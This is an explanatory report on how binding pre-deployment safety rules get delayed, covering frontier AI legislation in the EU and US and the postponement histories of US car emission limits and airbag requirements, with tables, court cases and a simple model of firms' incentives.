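# Postponement of binding pre-deployment safety requirements for frontier AI models

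## What a pre-deployment requirement is and how its date can move

A pre-deployment requirement is a legal duty that a company must meet before it releases a product. Carmakers must show that a new car meets exhaust limits before selling it, and makers of many medical devices need a certificate from an outside body. In the 2020s, legislators in Europe and the United States began writing such duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

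Laws of this type often take effect later than planned because companies or regulators ask for more time after the legislature sets a date. Some dates move repeatedly, and a few are postponed permanently. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The United States has no federal pre-deployment requirement that could be postponed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* expects frontier safety bills to gain momentum in 2027, though the president can still veto them and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

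Statutes usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, often together with the developer's revenue. One Senate bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead counts any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. A developer can check the compute figure before training starts, but an unchanged model can stop meeting the benchmark definition as newer models improve. The EU's AI Act uses two other categories. A high-risk AI system either serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, or works as a safety part of a regulated product. General-purpose AI models with systemic risk are the most capable models, and their providers have added duties to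 evaluate them and reduce risk.

### Duties before release

A testing duty requires someone to test the model for specified dangers before the public can use it. For example, the developer might have to measure how much the model helps an unskilled person carry out a cyberattack. Under the Senate bill just mentioned, the government would run the tests, and developers would have to hand over their models for testing.

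A reporting duty requires a developer to give an authority certain information by a set point. Providers in the EU, for example, must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

An approval duty forbids release until an authority approves it, just as an aircraft may not fly without an airworthiness certificate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a version for AI in which the regulator reviews independent test results. If the results do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before approving release.

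An audit duty brings in an independent examiner. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed requiring such audits before release. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) says audits "produce reports, not licenses" and objects that a system can pass one and still go into unlawful or unsafe use. Unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad finding, the developer has also met its duty once the audit is finished, whatever the auditor found.

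These duties differ in how much the state must build before they can start. A reporting duty needs little more than an office to receive the reports. An approval duty needs tests, thresholds and officials able to judge the results. If any of these is late, the regulator must either allow products onto the market unexamined or keep them all off it. EU product law has the same weakness. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must show that it meets legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For some products, a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated for the work, must carry out the assessment. Manufacturers also rely on harmonised standards, European technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance.

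Voluntary commitments can have the same content as binding requirements but lack their legal force. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so a signatory could break its promise by dropping its auditor without breaking the law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades the two separately, with one indicator for approval, licensing or filing requirements and another for the testing records that developers choose to publish.

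Duties that begin after release, such as reporting accidents and monitoring a product in use, are separate from pre-deployment requirements, but many bills include both. Cantwell's framework, for example, combines mandatory incident reporting with audits. A frontier safety law that imposes only post-release duties can be binding and still leave a developer free to release a model that nobody has tested.

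### The four dates in a law's life

A law is adopted when the legislature passes it or an agency issues the final rule. It then enters into force, which makes its text part of the law. Firms must obey the duty from the application date. Enforcement comes last, when an authority may investigate and punish.

*What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, a note by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains why legislators leave a gap between the two dates. An EU regulation commonly enters into force 20 days after publication, but authorities and firms may need much longer to prepare. Until the application date, nobody can enforce the regulation's obligations or use the rights it creates. US agency rules have a similar pair of dates. *Unreasonable Delays* (Heinzerling, 2018) distinguishes a rule's effective date, when it becomes law, from its compliance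 date, by which firms must conform or face a penalty.

A rule usually becomes enforceable on the date it starts to apply. The EU's rules for the most advanced AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the EU set enforcement to start a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), enforcement includes powers to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

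In an invented example, a parliament adopts a Model Testing Act on 1 March 2030, and the Act enters into force on 1 April 2030. From 1 April 2032, developers must test every new frontier model, and from 1 April 2033, a regulator may fine them. One developer plans a release for June 2033. The table shows how a two-year delay to each of the Act's dates would affect that release, with the other dates unchanged unless noted.

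| What slips by two years | New date | Effect on the June 2033 release |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1 March 2032 | If the Act counts its periods from adoption, the duty starts in 2034 and the model can go out untested. If it names calendar dates, the duty holds and the developer has had a month's notice of the final text. |
| Entry into force | 1 April 2032 | The developer must test. It has known the text since 2030, but the regulator had no legal basis to prepare until the day the duty began. |
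| Application | 1 April 2034 | The developer may lawfully release without testing, and the regulator's power to fine has nothing to act on. |
| Enforcement | 1 April 2035 | The developer must test. If it does not, it breaks the law and the regulator cannot yet fine it. |

A regulator can delay a rule's entry into force without changing its compliance date. The US Department of Energy (2025), for example, postponed one rule's effective date to 20 May 2025 but left the compliance date at 16 July.

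Slippage is the time between the application date first set and the date the duty actually applied. In the invented case, it is two years if the application date moves and zero if only the enforcement date does, although a developer willing to break the law might behave the same way in both. Deferral is the wider term for any legal or practical step that delays a duty's effect beyond the date first set, so counting slippage alone misses some deferral. Loose language can also lead to errors in measuring slippage. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gives 2 August 2025 as the date the Act came into force, but the Act had already been in force for a year, and some of its duties began to apply that day. *Article 113* of the Act sets different application dates for different chapters, so a report that "the AI Act" is late may be true of only some chapters.

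### Means of deferral

Governments, courts and legislatures have ten main ways to make a duty bite later, or never:

- Amending the date: the legislature, or the agency that made the rule, rewrites the text so that the duty applies later.
- A trigger tied to standards or guidance: the duty starts only once an authority has issued, or confirmed the existence of, the technical documents that firms need in order to comply.
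- Suspension on a firm's petition: a firm persuades the regulator that it cannot comply in time, and the regulator lifts the duty for a set period.
- Grandfathering: the law exempts products or models already on the market, for a time or for good.
- Enforcement discretion: the authority chooses not to penalise breaches of a duty that is legally in force.
- A court stay or annulment: a judge suspends the rule while hearing a challenge to it, or strikes it down.
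- A missed rulemaking deadline: the agency that must write the detailed rule fails to do so by the date in the statute, and firms have nothing specific to obey.
- Replacement by a weaker law: the legislature repeals the duty before it applies and passes a lighter one.
- Preemption: in the United States, federal law overrides state law, whether or not it imposes an equivalent duty.
- Never enacting the rule: the bill or proposal lapses and no date ever arrives.

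How easily outsiders can contest a delay depends heavily on which of these a government picks. US courts treat the date as part of the rule. Heinzerling recounts a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made a new rule when it indefinitely postponed limits on toxic water pollutants. The court reasoned that an agency could otherwise take a rule through the full public procedure and then repeal it by never letting it start. In 2017 the EPA argued that no court could review its 90-day stay of methane limits because the stay was not a final decision. The judges rejected this argument, comparing it to a claim that incurring a debt has legal consequences but forgiving one does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* adds that courts have also stopped agencies from using a provision on postponement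 during litigation to move the compliance dates of rules already in effect. Short freezes mostly escape review because they end before anyone can bring a case.

Enforcement discretion faces much weaker checks. The agency announces that it will not pursue violations for some period, though they remain unlawful. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts presume that they may not review such choices. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) notes two possible exceptions: a statute that specifies when the agency must act, and a policy so extreme that it abandons the agency's responsibilities. It finds that lower courts have rarely had occasion to clarify either. Take Care's *An Airtight Opinion on Fugitive Emissions* explains that a stay changes what firms are obliged to do, while non-enforcement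 changes only how likely they are to be made to do it. A firm that relies on non-enforcement therefore runs the risk that the next administrator will decide to enforce the requirement.

Agencies often miss rulemaking deadlines, and courts do not automatically order them to act. A court weighs factors such as the agency's competing priorities and any danger to health from waiting. Congress sometimes includes a "hammer" provision that takes effect if the agency misses the deadline, for example by making its proposed rule binding.

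Cass (2019) defends stays on grounds other than delay, arguing that they spare firms the cost of complying with rules of doubtful legality and that court review is sometimes meaningful only with a stay. But if the court later upholds the rule, the public has gone without it for the length of the case. The executive can also use litigation for its own purposes. *Presidential Transitions*, by Davis Noll and Revesz, describes how the first Trump administration asked courts to pause pending cases over Obama-era rules and also suspended finished rules itself.

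Triggers and grandfathering attract less notice because they are usually agreed when a requirement is first adopted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* lists final rules that take effect after an indeterminate period, "such as when regulatory guidance is issued." With such a trigger, whoever writes the guidance controls the date. Grandfathering benefits firms that get to market early. Under the EU's amended AI rules, lawfully selling one unit of a high-risk system exempts all later units of the same type until the design changes significantly.

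Federal preemption can remove a state duty that firms already obey. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a draft House bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, including what they do before deployment.

### Reasons given for delay

Those who request a delay make three main arguments. The first is that complying on the present schedule would cost more than the protection is worth. The second is that firms are not ready because they lack the technology, staff or test data. The third is that the regulator is not ready because it has not supplied the standards, guidance, testing bodies or officials that compliance depends on.

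In principle, each reason for delay calls for a different remedy. An objection to cost is often an argument for a lighter duty, because waiting does not by itself make a duty cheap. Firms that are not ready need a fixed period long enough to build what they lack. If the regulator is the obstacle, the date could depend on the regulator's progress. The Commission proposed this for high-risk AI, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the Council and the Parliament refused and chose fixed dates.

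The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) combines several arguments for postponement. According to its recitals, late standards and late national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs by more than keeping the original date could justify. The new dates also give firms time to adapt, which accounts for part of the delay's length. The recitals don't show whether the original date would have been kept if the standards had been on time.

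Incentives make readiness even harder to judge. Firms know their own readiness better than any official does, and a firm that wants a delay has reason to understate it. A firm that expects a delay has reason to put off preparing, and its unreadiness then helps bring the delay about. Regulators can also claim to be unready when they want a different rule. In 2017 the EPA used a clause for cases of "insufficient information" to postpone a step in applying its new ozone standard. Heinzerling shows that the missing information was to come from the EPA's own reconsideration of the standard. The agency dropped the delay the day after state attorneys general sued.

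Two kinds of evidence help show whether a stated reason for delay is sincere. If one firm complied on time, compliance was possible, at least for a firm like it. If requests for delay continue once the missing standard or testing body is in place, its absence was probably not the whole reason.

### The cases

The record below covers four product-safety laws and three sets of AI rules. They serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The class is small, and it is skewed because hard-fought laws are both the best documented and the most likely to be delayed. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they can show which conditions tend to precede a delay.

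The US car emission limits of 1970 are the classic technology-forcing standard, a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so industry must develop technology that can. The US airbag rules were first proposed in 1969, and the process took almost three decades and involved the regulator, Congress and the courts. The EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is the nearest precedent for compulsory outside audits of AI models because it depends on outside auditors called notified bodies. EU chemicals registration is included because it kept its dates, and we could not learn what protects a deadline from postponed laws alone.

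The AI cases allow closer comparisons. In the same year, the same EU institutions postponed one group of duties in the AI Act and kept another. Among US states, Colorado's law can be compared with those of California, New York and Illinois. A count of late laws would leave out federal pre-release testing, because Congress has never enacted that duty and so has never set a date for it.

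## US car emission limits, 1970 to 1981

On 31 December 1970 the U.S. Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars, from model year 1975, emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. From model year 1976, new cars also had to emit at least 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models actually emitted. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide limit before it took effect.

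The limits were strictly pre-deployment requirements, because a manufacturer could not sell a new car without a certificate of conformity. The EPA issued a certificate only if tests showed that the model met the limits. Each certificate lasted at most a year, and manufacturers faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold without one. Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Congress let manufacturers choose the technology.

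Earlier federal limits had required only what the industry could already do. In 1967 the cabinet secretary responsible complained that the technology "has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling central to this section. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished policy on pollution devices and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set the limits, according to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare.

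### The refusal of 1972

Congress recognised that carmakers might not be able to meet the limits by 1975, so it added a suspension clause. A manufacturer could ask the EPA to suspend a limit for one year, and the agency had to answer within 60 days. The EPA could agree only if it found that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- manufacturers had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
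- the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences and other information did not indicate that the technology was available.

If the EPA granted a suspension, it also had to set interim limits as strict as the available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) followed within weeks. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five on 12 May. The EPA had data from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and nobody had driven any of them the full 50,000 miles.

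Ruckelshaus therefore relied on a forecast. The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that burns off pollutants over a metal catalyst. For Ford and Chrysler, the EPA took the emissions of a converter-equipped car at 4,000 miles, by which point a new engine has settled down, and projected them forward:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

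The EPA also adjusted for lead in petrol, which damages catalysts, and for differences between prototypes and production cars, and it assumed that owners would replace the converter once. On this basis, Ruckelshaus concluded that the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable. The National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology was not available at the time, though larger manufacturers might be able to comply under certain conditions.

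### Which mistake would cost more

The four American applicants appealed, and on 10 February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges did not trust the agency's forecast, but they allowed the agency to count technology that engineers could reasonably be expected to finish before 1975. GM had argued that the technology had to exist already when the company applied.

For Ford, the EPA used an average deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which implied that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged. The Academy had used 2.5. The choice of factor could decide whether a car met the hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile. For example, a hypothetical car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and 0.75 under the Academy's. The GM forecast was weaker still, because it described a car that nobody had built.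 The EPA took emissions from GM cars without converters and assumed that converters tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on the GM cars.

The court then compared the harm from wrongly granting a suspension with the harm from wrongly refusing one. If the EPA granted a suspension and the technology turned out to be ready, new cars would be dirtier for a year. The Academy expected this to have little effect on total emissions because 1974 models already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Refusing a suspension might even increase pollution if the poor performance and higher prices of new cars led drivers to keep their old ones.

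If the EPA refused to suspend the limits and the technology was not ready, the agency could in theory stop the largest carmakers from selling cars. The judges thought it would never do so, because about one American job in seven depended on the car. They expected it to relax the limits at the last minute instead. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax a limit later but could hardly reimpose one after companies had relied on its suspension.

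The court objected that relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had prepared best. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM, and the cleaner cars of the time accelerated less well and stalled more often. If the EPA relaxed the limits to what GM could meet, Ford would have paid for equipment that made its cars less attractive than GM's. The judges concluded that wrongly refusing to suspend the limits would do more harm than wrongly suspending them, so the EPA had to show that its forecast was reliable before it could refuse.

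Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

The court compared a single extra year of pollution with the possible closure of an industry. It described the 1976 deadline as absolute and denied that its reasoning supported any further suspension. The court thought a limited exception would make the main rule easier to enforce. But one more year of pollution always looks small beside the possible closure of an industry, so the comparison favours delay every time, and a regulator that repeats it each year can postpone a limit indefinitely.

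### The 1973 suspension and its interim limits

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. The technology had improved considerably by then. According to his decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), six cars in GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three met the 1975 limits while two came close. He thought models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass certification.

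Ruckelshaus was less sure that factories could fit converters to every car. The industry expected to sell at least ten million cars in model year 1975 and had never mass-produced converters. To keep to the schedule, carmakers had skipped the usual stage of trying a new part on some models first. A shortage or an assembly fault could stop production and put people out of work. Ruckelshaus noted that the carmakers had an obvious interest in sounding pessimistic. He gave weight to similar warnings from two catalyst suppliers because they would lose sales if there was a delay.

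He decided to phase the converters in. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national total, could emit no more than 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. He expected every new passenger car there to need a converter to meet these limits. Ford and GM had themselves proposed starting in California. Elsewhere the interim limits were 1.5 and 15 grams, and he thought most models could meet them without converters.

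The interim limits required most of the reduction Congress had wanted. An uncontrolled car emitted 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The national interim limits were 83 percent below those levels, and the suspended limits would have been about 95 percent below. The interim limits covered a little over half of the gap between the 1974 limits and the suspended ones. Manufacturers introduced catalytic converters in model year 1975, the year Congress had first chosen, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). These converters treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and a three-way version that also treated nitrogen oxides followed in 1981.

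### Oil, recession and threatened closures

Carmakers had warned from the beginning that the law might halt production. *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page by the advocacy group Cry Wolf Project, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford saying this in 1970 and Ernest Starkman of GM in 1972. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said during the debate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown were near. His statement reassured workers, but carmakers could also infer from it that Congress would probably move the deadline if enough of them missed it.

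After the oil embargo of October 1973, the industry could also argue that emission controls increased fuel use. The Academy had estimated that recycling exhaust gas through the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides could lower fuel economy by up to 12 percent. The argument against converters was weaker. Six months before the embargo, Ruckelshaus had found that concerns about their effect on fuel use had diminished significantly. *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), a history of the industry by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, describes the oil crisis as an opportunity for carmakers.

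The EPA had already suspended the 1976 nitrogen oxide limit for a year in July 1973. Congress then postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to model year 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978 in *Public Law 93-319* (1974), an energy law that also made it easier for power plants to burn coal. The law let manufacturers request another one-year suspension for 1977. The 1970 Act had forbidden the EPA to suspend any limit for more than one year, but that restriction did not bind Congress.

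Manufacturers soon asked for the new suspension. By early 1975 the country was in recession. The journalist Constance Holden reported that the EPA had previously enforced the law if the technology existed, but now had to weigh health against fuel prices and an economy "in shambles." Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus, granted the suspension in March. His main stated reason was new evidence that converters gave off sulphuric acid, whereas the earlier objection had been that converters might not work.

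The suspended limits were now due to apply to 1978 models. In the summer of 1977, carmakers were preparing to build cars that did not meet the limits, and selling those cars would have been illegal. Congress amended the Clean Air Act that August. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes the amendments as an effort to clarify the law after missed standards, moved deadlines and court disputes, while keeping its basic approach.

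The table gives national limits in grams per mile. Dates are model years.

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 Act | First date | Interim limits | Final date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 from 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 from 1975; 7.0 in 1980 | 1981 | 6 years, and up to 8 for engines with a waiver |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 in 1975 and 1976; 2.0 from 1977 | 1981, at a weaker limit of 1.0 | 5 years to the weaker limit; 18 years to 0.4, which Congress phased in from 1994 |

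The delay allowed more pollution even with interim limits in place. A 1975 car emitting exactly the national interim limits would release about 55 kilograms more hydrocarbons and 580 kilograms more carbon monoxide over 50,000 miles than a car at the suspended limits. For ten million cars, allowing for California's stricter limits, the difference is roughly half a million tonnes of hydrocarbons and 5.5 million tonnes of carbon monoxide. These figures are rough because real cars ran above or below their limits. They also cover only one model year, while the hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late.

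The delay also spared the industry some risk, though it is hard to know how much. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that the sharp tightening of limits in 1975 and 1979–1981 had only a minor effect on total new car sales. But carmakers had extra time before both tightenings, so the study cannot show whether the original schedule would have stopped production.

### Why a company might choose not to prepare

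*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) analyses the conflict over car emissions using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) considers rules that require companies to invest heavily in advance. If companies do not invest, enforcing such a rule can be very costly to society. The government may therefore announce a strict deadline in good faith but later have good reason to abandon it, and companies can foresee this.

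A simple version compares the cost of complying with the penalty a company expects to pay if it does not comply. Let p be the chance that the government postpones the rule. The company invests only if

(1 − p) × penalty > cost

In an invented example, compliance costs a company 40 and the penalty for not complying is 100. If the chance of postponement is 0.5, the expected penalty is 50 and the company invests. If the chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is 30 and the company waits. It stops investing once the chance of postponement passes 0.6.

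The chance of postponement, p, also depends on what companies do. Suppose p is 0.3 if most of the industry prepares and 0.8 if most of it does not. A company that expects its rivals to prepare faces an expected penalty of 70 for not preparing, so it prepares too. If it expects them to wait, the expected penalty is only 20, so it waits too. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, even though costs and technology are the same.

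The penalty of $10,000 per car looked more than large enough to deter carmakers from waiting, but few people believed the government would collect it. Ruckelshaus accepted an Academy estimate that emission controls on a converter-equipped 1975 car would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model. On those figures, a carmaker could expect to save money by waiting only if the chance of postponement were above 98 percent, though this leaves out the cost of research and the risk that it might fail. Penalties on ten million cars would have come to $100 billion, and the court had already said that the EPA would never shut the industry down. A smaller penalty that the government was willing to impose might have put more pressure on carmakers.

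GM and Ford committed to factories and tools before engineers had finished the final design, so the record does not show that carmakers simply refused to invest. Other facts do fit the theory. GM had concentrated on a different type of catalyst from the one the EPA judged most effective, and Ruckelshaus suggested in 1972 that carmakers had slowed progress by not working closely with their suppliers. Chrysler reported that up to 40 percent of its catalysts had failed, but it had tested them on driving cycles designed to overstress parts, and cars on those cycles had suffered about ten times as many component failures as cars in ordinary use.

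In the suspension hearings, the EPA could compel carmakers and their suppliers to hand over test results. This helped it judge how ready the carmakers were, using evidence it could not have got from an applicant's own summary. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how the agency used its assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 to produce technical knowledge for itself and for others, including suppliers and consumer advocates.

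Researchers have since used the case to study when technology-forcing works. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, examine what is critical to implementing such a policy. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare emission controls with safety technologies in the same industry, where airbags also arrived years behind schedule. The emission limits missed Congress's dates by years, but carmakers put a new technology on the road in the first year Congress had named.

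The simple model treats compliance as all or nothing, so it has no place for interim limits. It also leaves out the disadvantage to a company that prepares for a rule the government then relaxes, which was the court's concern about Ford. If that disadvantage costs the company 20 in the invented example, it stops investing once p passes 0.5 instead of 0.6.

Competition can instead encourage companies to invest. If a company that waits loses 15 in sales to cleaner rivals whether or not the government postpones the rule, it keeps investing until p reaches 0.75. Rivals that comply early also make it harder for other companies to claim that compliance is impossible. In 1973 Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell significant numbers of 1975 models with new types of engine that needed no converter. Ruckelshaus expected these cars to run cleaner than seemed possible with conventional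 engines. But the two companies could supply only a small share of the market, and he granted the suspension because the rest of the industry could not switch engines in time.

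## US airbag rules, 1969 to 1998

Congress set the dates for car emission limits in the Clean Air Act, but it let the Department of Transportation write the crash protection rules and choose their dates. In July 1969 the department proposed requiring airbags in new cars by 1 January 1972. Its first final rule set a date of 1 July 1973 for front-seat crash protection. The requirement took effect for the first cars in September 1986 and for all new cars in September 1989, 13 and 16 years after that date. Airbags themselves became compulsory in every new car only in September 1997.

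The rule was part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, whose original 1967 version required only seat belts. Few people wore them, so the department turned to automatic restraints, also called passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. An airbag inflates when a sensor detects a crash and then deflates, all within half a second. An automatic belt moves into place when the door closes. Standard 208 limited the forces on a dummy in a crash test and let manufacturers choose the device. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency within the department, ran the process.

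### Thirteen years of new dates

The government issued about 60 notices on the requirement between 1969 and 1981, according to *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court opinion on its repeal. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | Who acted | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Department of Transportation | Proposed airbags by January 1972 | Few people wore belts |
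| November 1970 | NHTSA | Front seats by July 1973, all seats by July 1974 | Comments and new technical data |
| March 1971 | NHTSA | August 1973 | To match the industry's model year |
| February 1972 | NHTSA | August 1975, with belts and an ignition interlock allowed until then | More time for manufacturers |
| December 1972 | Federal appeals court | Delay until a reasonable time after NHTSA specified a better dummy | Test not objective |
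| October 1974 | Congress | Banned the interlock and took a veto over future rules | Public anger |
| 1975 | NHTSA | August 1976 | The court ruling and the 1974 law |
| December 1976 | Secretary William Coleman | Indefinite suspension | Expected public resistance |
| July 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams | Large cars from September 1981, all cars by September 1983 | Lives saved, with time to prepare factories |
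| April 1981 | NHTSA under Secretary Andrew Lewis | Large cars from September 1982 | Weak economy and car industry |
| October 1981 | NHTSA | Rescission | Owners would detach the planned belts |
| June 1983 | Supreme Court | Overturned the rescission | No adequate explanation |
| September 1983 | Department of Transportation | One-year suspension | Time to consider the ruling |
| July 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole | 10 percent of cars from September 1986, all from September 1989, with an escape clause | Lives saved by belt laws or automatic restraints |
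| December 1991 | Congress | Airbags in all new cars from September 1997 | To end the option of automatic belts |

NHTSA postponed the July 1973 date by about two years before any court ruled. The court ruling on test dummies and the 1974 law added another year. The other ten years of delay followed two political reversals. Coleman's suspension and the new timetable that followed it added five years, and the delay and rescission of 1981 added five more.

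Carmakers asked for most of the early changes to the rule. They complained in court that it kept changing, but Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, replied that nearly all the amendments were made in response to their own comments and petitions. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history supported by the insurers' road safety institute, also links one delay in the early 1970s to a presidential intervention.

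### The dummy that held up the rule

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged the rule in the appeals court. They argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The judges ruled that NHTSA could also require devices that still needed development, because Congress had passed the law to make carmakers develop safety technology. NHTSA could extend the date if the technology needed more work.

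The court sided with the companies on the crash test. To check compliance, testers would crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour and measure the forces on a dummy with instruments inside it. The law required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms," which the court took to mean that the same test, repeated exactly, must give the same result. NHTSA's dummy specification, borrowed from the Society of Automotive Engineers, allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the force on the head. It also defined the chest and head too loosely. Two identical cars could therefore get different results, one passing and one failing, even if both dummies met the specification. Evaluators of AI models also face this difficulty.

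The engineers' committee that wrote the test dummy specification had warned that it was only a guide. NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available. It promised a better one later and said that, until then, it would not penalise a company for failing a government test if the dummies alone caused the failure. The court found that the promise not to penalise companies substituted the agency's judgement for a measurement. It held that the government may require companies to invent a safety device, but may not require them to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time.

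Judge William Miller dissented, fearing that the decision would postpone a promising device indefinitely. He considered the injury limits to be the standard and the dummy merely a way to check compliance that NHTSA and the industry could improve later.

NHTSA fixed the test within a year or so of the ruling. Rhule, in a paper on crash dummies, dates the new specifications to 1973. The agency then moved its deadline by a year, partly because of the 1974 law. The bad test method stopped the rule completely, but only briefly, because engineers already knew which parts of the dummy they had left undefined.

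### The ignition interlock

From August 1973 manufacturers could fit automatic restraints or, for the next two years, seat belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until front-seat occupants buckled up. Most chose the interlock. Belt use rose briefly, according to *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (Wright, 1979), but the device annoyed drivers so much that many disabled it. In October 1974 Congress banned both the interlock and continuous warning buzzers. It also required the Department of Transportation to submit any future standard that belts alone could not meet, so that the two houses could veto it.

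Drivers had objected to a device that forced them to act. An airbag requires no action, but Coleman still expected similar resistance to automatic restraints. He found them technically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement and chose a demonstration instead. Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with airbags and General Motors 300,000, while Volkswagen would supply at least 125,000 cars with automatic belts. Three insurers offered a 30 percent discount on medical cover.

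Adams, who took over within weeks, thought the interlock was a poor guide to public opinion and saw no need to wait. In 1977 he issued a compulsory rule that gave manufacturers four years before the first cars had to comply. The manufacturers then dropped the demonstration, as their agreement allowed. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued over the wait, but the court held that a technology-forcing rule had to allow for what manufacturers could produce and what the public would accept. As a result, there was no large trial and no requirement in force, and by 1979 only about 12,000 cars on American roads had airbags.

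The interlock ban also changed the design of automatic belts. NHTSA's 1971 proposal had called for non-detachable belts. In April 1974 the agency allowed belts with an ordinary latch, provided that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from leaving them undone. After the ban, it dropped both safeguards but still allowed the latch.

### The rescission of 1981

Lewis reopened the rule in February 1981, about a month after taking office, citing high unemployment, depressed sales and losses at the largest carmakers. In April the White House announced a one-year delay and a proposal to abolish the requirement as part of a package to help the industry, according to the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). By October, manufacturers had spent much of the $550 million they needed to invest in the new equipment.

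NHTSA gave a different reason when it rescinded the requirement that month. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Manufacturers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, which the rule allowed, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency therefore concluded that it could not justify a cost of about $1 billion for equipment that might save few lives.

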